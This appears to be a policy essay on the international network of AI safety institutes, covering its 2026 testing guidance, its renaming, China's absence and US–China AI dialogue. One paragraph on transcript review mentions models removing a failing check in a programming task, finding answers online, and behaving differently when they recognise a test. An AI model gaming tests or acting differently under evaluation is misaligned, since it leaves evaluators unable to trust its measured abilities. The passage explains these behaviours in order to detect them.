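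A company choosing a chatbot for its customers can give every candidate the same instructions if it has already written the ones it will use. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should adapt its prompts to the model, because an attacker would. By this reasoning, the three institutes' scores on the pilot's reading test may not be estimates of the same quantity. The American score is the highest, so it is the closest to an estimate of what the model could do.

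Tuning a prompt on the same questions used for the final score is, according to the guidance, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. The score will partly reflect luck. Suppose a model would get half of all questions right with any prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 59% on average, but it would score only about 50% on new questions.

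The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators use perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves. They tune prompts and settings on about 70 to 80% of the questions and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, without looking at them during tuning. These shares are a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of questions matters more. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a final set of 25 would leave a margin of error of up to about 20 points either way.

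The guidance also asks evaluators to read transcripts, since a total score may not show why a model succeeded or failed. A model may have found the answers online or removed a failing check from a programming task. It may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any mention of this in its output, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When a language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human grades.

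### What the guidance leaves out

The document excludes much of what a safety institute might want to know:

- Agents: how well a model carries out long tasks with software tools.
- Safeguards: whether an attacker can get past a model's protections.
- Propensities: how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to what it is able to do.
- Human uplift: how much a model helps people with a task, compared with what they could do using, for example, an internet search.

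It also leaves out expert assessments, open-world evaluations, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. The last omission matters for governments because an evaluator can follow all the advice and produce a reliable score without learning how much danger the score represents. The members had asked for more in their 2024 statement on risk assessment.

Starting with automated tests makes practical sense. The network expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run, and it refers readers to other guides for agents and uplift studies. It says it may cover the excluded subjects later. The UK AI Security Institute said the members would next agree on further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

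The US is also working on one of the missing subjects, uplift studies. Its centre published a draft guide to them on 24 November 2026, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. An earlier American draft became the basis for the network's July guidance. This one could also become the basis for network guidance, though neither NIST nor the network has announced such a plan.

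### Did the network give up its purpose?

One reading is that the network's work changed along with the names. The members set out to study the risks of advanced AI, and they now describe their subject as measurement. They have not agreed whether a test should start from a theory of harm. Their two largest joint tests, in 2025, covered safeguards and agents, both of which the 2026 guidance excludes. The network has not announced a new joint test since the renaming.

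On the other reading, the US stayed in the network because the network took on a narrower, technical task. The Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, and told it to resist foreign regulation, but the administration could still support better measurement. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's guidance started from CAISI's draft. American participation is valuable because CAISI can test leading American models before their release.

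The timing fits this explanation, but no member has publicly given it as the reason for the new name. The US had stayed in the network under the old name, although it was absent from the reports on the 2025 joint tests. The renaming may have made active participation easier, but no public evidence shows that the US would have left without it.

The network's joint output has narrowed from trials that included fraud, leaks and harmful requests to advice on measuring capabilities, but saying that the network abandoned safety also goes too far. Even the early joint tests were mainly trials of method, so "measurement" describes them fairly well. The UK institute still studies loss of human control, and Singapore and South Korea tested agents for data leaks in 2026. The planned guidance on agents could reverse some of the narrowing if it covers harmful behaviour as well as skill.

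## Does the network help rival governments cooperate?

The network is plainly a case of diplomacy for science, because governments agreed to let their technical staff work together. It is harder to say whether it is also science for diplomacy, meaning cooperation that improves relations between governments. That term comes with no official checklist, but it suggests three tests:

- Do the participants include governments in serious dispute?
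- Does technical contact survive when politics worsens?
- Do the results feed into agreements?

These tests are an interpretation of the term, not an accepted standard, and a project can fail all three and still be good science.

### A Cold War yardstick

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could detect underground nuclear explosions by sharing seismic data. Governments were unlikely to accept a ban on nuclear tests if they could not tell a secret test from an earthquake. The group included scientists from the US, the Soviet Union and neutral countries such as Sweden. They worked out how to record and exchange the data, and tested the system in large trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

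The group kept working and held its first trial even though the Soviet Union had walked out of missile talks with the US in late 1983 and boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics the next summer. The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments completed in 1996, drew heavily on the group's trials. The treaty has never entered into force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so, but the monitoring stations are in use.

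The group therefore passes all three tests, although it took twenty years to do so and the network has had only two years. The group also worked with a possible treaty in mind from the start, whereas no government has given the network a comparable task.

### China's absence

Most of the network's members are allies or close partners of the US. The rivalry that matters most for advanced AI is between the US and China, and China is not a member.

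China took part in the summits that led to the network. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised support for "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of advanced AI, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). It also attended the Seoul summit but was not among the governments that proposed a network of institutes there. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings in San Francisco.

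It is unclear why China stayed outside the network. DigiChina reported speculation that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, that Chinese bureaucracy was slow, and that officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. The lack of a Chinese institute was probably at least part of the reason. China announced one in February 2025, but the UK AI Security Institute did not list China as a member in July 2026.

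Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) set out arguments for including China. It pointed out that China develops some of the most advanced AI and has been willing to discuss safety with other countries. An AI-enabled cyberattack could cross any border, and common testing practices would be more useful if they covered Chinese models too. The US might also learn more about China's AI. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials made a similar argument for direct talks with China, which they said would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses.

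The main argument against including China is security. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers must learn how to get the best performance out of it, and a rival could use the same techniques. The US has also raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. Members might therefore say less if Chinese officials attended meetings.

This objection applies more to what the network might do later than to what it has done so far. Its guidance is public, and its joint tests mostly used models that anyone could download. China can already read the results. But if members want to do more sensitive work later, admitting a rival could make that impossible.

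Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership as a compromise. Core members would have established institutes and strong cybersecurity, along with voting rights and access to all shared resources. Associate members could join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote. Observers would contribute expertise to particular projects.

China could be an associate, or individual Chinese scientists and research centres could be observers without their government. The UK did something similar at Bletchley, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings and not others. A project with a fixed end date would limit the risk further, since members could decline to renew it if it went badly. The network has not publicly adopted the plan.

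### A counterpart that does not test models

If the network invited China, the obvious representative would be the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. CnAISDA held its launch event in Paris during the February 2025 summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main function was to represent China abroad.

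CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Its leading figures, who are influential in China and well known abroad, include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner. Several of them have warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years. Singer and colleagues considered the government's backing of CnAISDA credible but could not establish the exact relationship between the two.

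The association is a weaker partner for technical work. It does not test models, though some of its member institutions do. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). A joint test would therefore need a body such as the Shanghai laboratory, which has published a risk assessment of Chinese and foreign models.

US policy is another obstacle. In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI, and AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage exchange.

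### Where Chinese and Western scientists meet

Chinese and Western researchers have worked together on AI safety outside the network. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists, had five sessions between October 2023 and early 2026. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human control. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems.

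Singapore has provided another meeting place. A conference there in April 2025 led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China. Roy Choudhury (2026) reported in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* that more than 100 scientists and other participants from 13 countries came to a second conference in 2026. They worked on an update to the list that would add society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse. A Singaporean government agency organised the event, with support from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. A member of the network can thus bring the two sides together, but Singapore did so through a separate forum.

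These contacts have also lasted. Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University that began in 2019. It continued for twelve rounds, through a trade war and two changes of US president, and produced a glossary of AI terms as each country understands them. Li attributes this partly to private funding, which meant neither government had to approve a budget.

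That independence leaves the dialogues with weak ties to US policy. Li finds that the Americans who attend them and those who advise Congress on AI strategy mostly work in separate circles, and that there is no procedure for incorporating the glossary's definitions into US standards. Chinese researchers are closer to the state, so their foreign partners may wonder whose views they are hearing.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that exchanges led by scientists can make AI safety less political, because scientists are more comfortable than politicians with uncertainty and scrutiny, but that governments can co-opt or reframe scientific advice. The network's staff are scientists and testers who work for governments, so they should find it easier to reach ministers but harder to ignore political instructions.

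### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk directly. Their first attempt, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

The United States and China revived talks in May 2026, around President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that officials attributed the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. According to a source cited by Quartz (2026), China wanted technical engagement this time rather than political talks.

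US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They scheduled the next exchange for November.

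No public evidence shows that the network contributed to any of this. The announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention the network. The immediate cause was a new model, the lead American official was the treasury secretary, and the September talks took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US institute may have advised its government privately, but that would not show that the network helped.

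The network could still help rival governments cooperate. After the failure in Geneva, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recommended that both countries send technical experts along with senior officials. An incident channel also needs a shared understanding of what counts as an incident. The governments that proposed the network in Seoul mentioned monitoring incidents as a possible task, but the network's published guidance is about testing models.

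It is too early to know whether the new channel would survive a crisis. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* notes that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they draw on military talks about safety at sea to argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it is regular, narrow and useful to both.

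### Pressure to choose a side

The two rivals were competing for partners while they prepared to talk. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, a year after China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it. Nine more joined within about a month (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). China promotes the organisation by appealing to "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country has the right to choose how it develops AI.

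WAICO and the network have different purposes, so a country could have good reasons to belong to both. But in August Stanciuc reported that the US was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. Such a demand would make it harder for the network to admit China or members of WAICO. It could also cause problems for a country such as Singapore, whose value as a host depends on being acceptable to both sides.

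### Disputes among the members

The members also disagree with one another. The US objects to foreign regulation of American AI, and the EU AI Office is a regulator. In February 2025, the US and the UK refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which 61 countries and blocs signed. The US also imposed new tariffs on goods from its fellow members that year.

Technical contact continued despite all this. The US hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025, and American draft guidelines became the basis for the network's guidance in 2026. This is some evidence that specialists can keep working while their governments argue, which is the second test. But the US kept its institute's staff away from the Paris summit and does not appear among the participants in the joint tests of 2025.

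The network was also a fairly easy test of science diplomacy, because its members have embassies, trade talks and in many cases military alliances, and would still be in close contact if it closed. Soviet and American seismologists had far fewer other channels. The members have real disputes over regulation, which they managed by working on measurement and leaving the rules to each government. That is closer to coordination among allies than to diplomacy between rivals. The US even gave countering authoritarian influence as one of its reasons for taking part.

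The third test has a clearer answer, since no known treaty, law or formal standard is based on the network's work. The network's guidance draws on the American guidelines rather than the reverse, since the American draft came first. Singapore planned in 2026 to accredit private firms that test AI systems, and such a scheme could use the network's advice to outside testers. But Roy Choudhury describes the scheme as a continuation of Singapore's own testing programme and does not mention the network.

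This could change quickly, because the guidance dates only from July 2026 and standards usually take years. Adan and colleagues suggested a more direct route. Many AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out what they would do if a model became dangerous, but there was no agreement on what they should contain. The institutes could have worked out a common answer for governments to use and left each one to decide how much risk to accept.

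### Why allies hold back

Even friendly governments have reasons to withhold information from one another. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that these two institutes, the closest to the leading AI companies, should share information with the network unless it is commercially sensitive or a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. They should keep such information from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Thurnherr recommends deciding unclear cases individually.

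| Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute, testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results once a model is public |
| Keep from the network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, trade secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

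The commercial problem arises because the institutes lack legal powers. A company that lets the US institute test an unreleased model may stop doing so if the results go to nine other members, one of which is a regulator. Adan and colleagues add that companies probably cooperate with the American and British governments partly because they operate in those countries. The network as a whole has no such influence over them.

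The security problem is harder to solve because safety research and capability research overlap. Even a bare result can show a competitor which line of research is worth pursuing. For the most sensitive tests, Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Four members, Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so this would exclude most of the network from its most important work.

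Institutes may sometimes benefit from sharing less. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could leave them all using the same methods and making the same mistakes. But they must still compare results eventually, as they did in the joint tests, or nobody will notice the mistakes.

### Could common methods help rivals later?

The strongest argument that the network can help rival governments cooperate is that testing methods can spread beyond its members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, for its own risk assessment. If Chinese and American testers used similar methods, each government could test its own models and both could understand the results. They would need to exchange far fewer secrets than in a joint test, and the network's guidance would give them a starting point for those methods.

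But governments can use the same software without trusting the results. In the Group of Scientific Experts, both sides helped design the monitoring system, so neither could easily dismiss it as the other's invention. China did not help write the network's guidance, which builds on an American draft. Chinese officials could accept every technical point and still refuse to use the document to settle a dispute.

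Critics could call the network a club of allies, with the real US–China diplomacy happening elsewhere. Defenders could reply that the network never promised to mediate between rivals, and that allies can share more when no rival is present. This defence would be stronger with public evidence of that deeper sharing. Most of what the network has published, such as testing standards and results for publicly available models, would be fairly safe to show China as well, and the public record does not show whether members share more in private.
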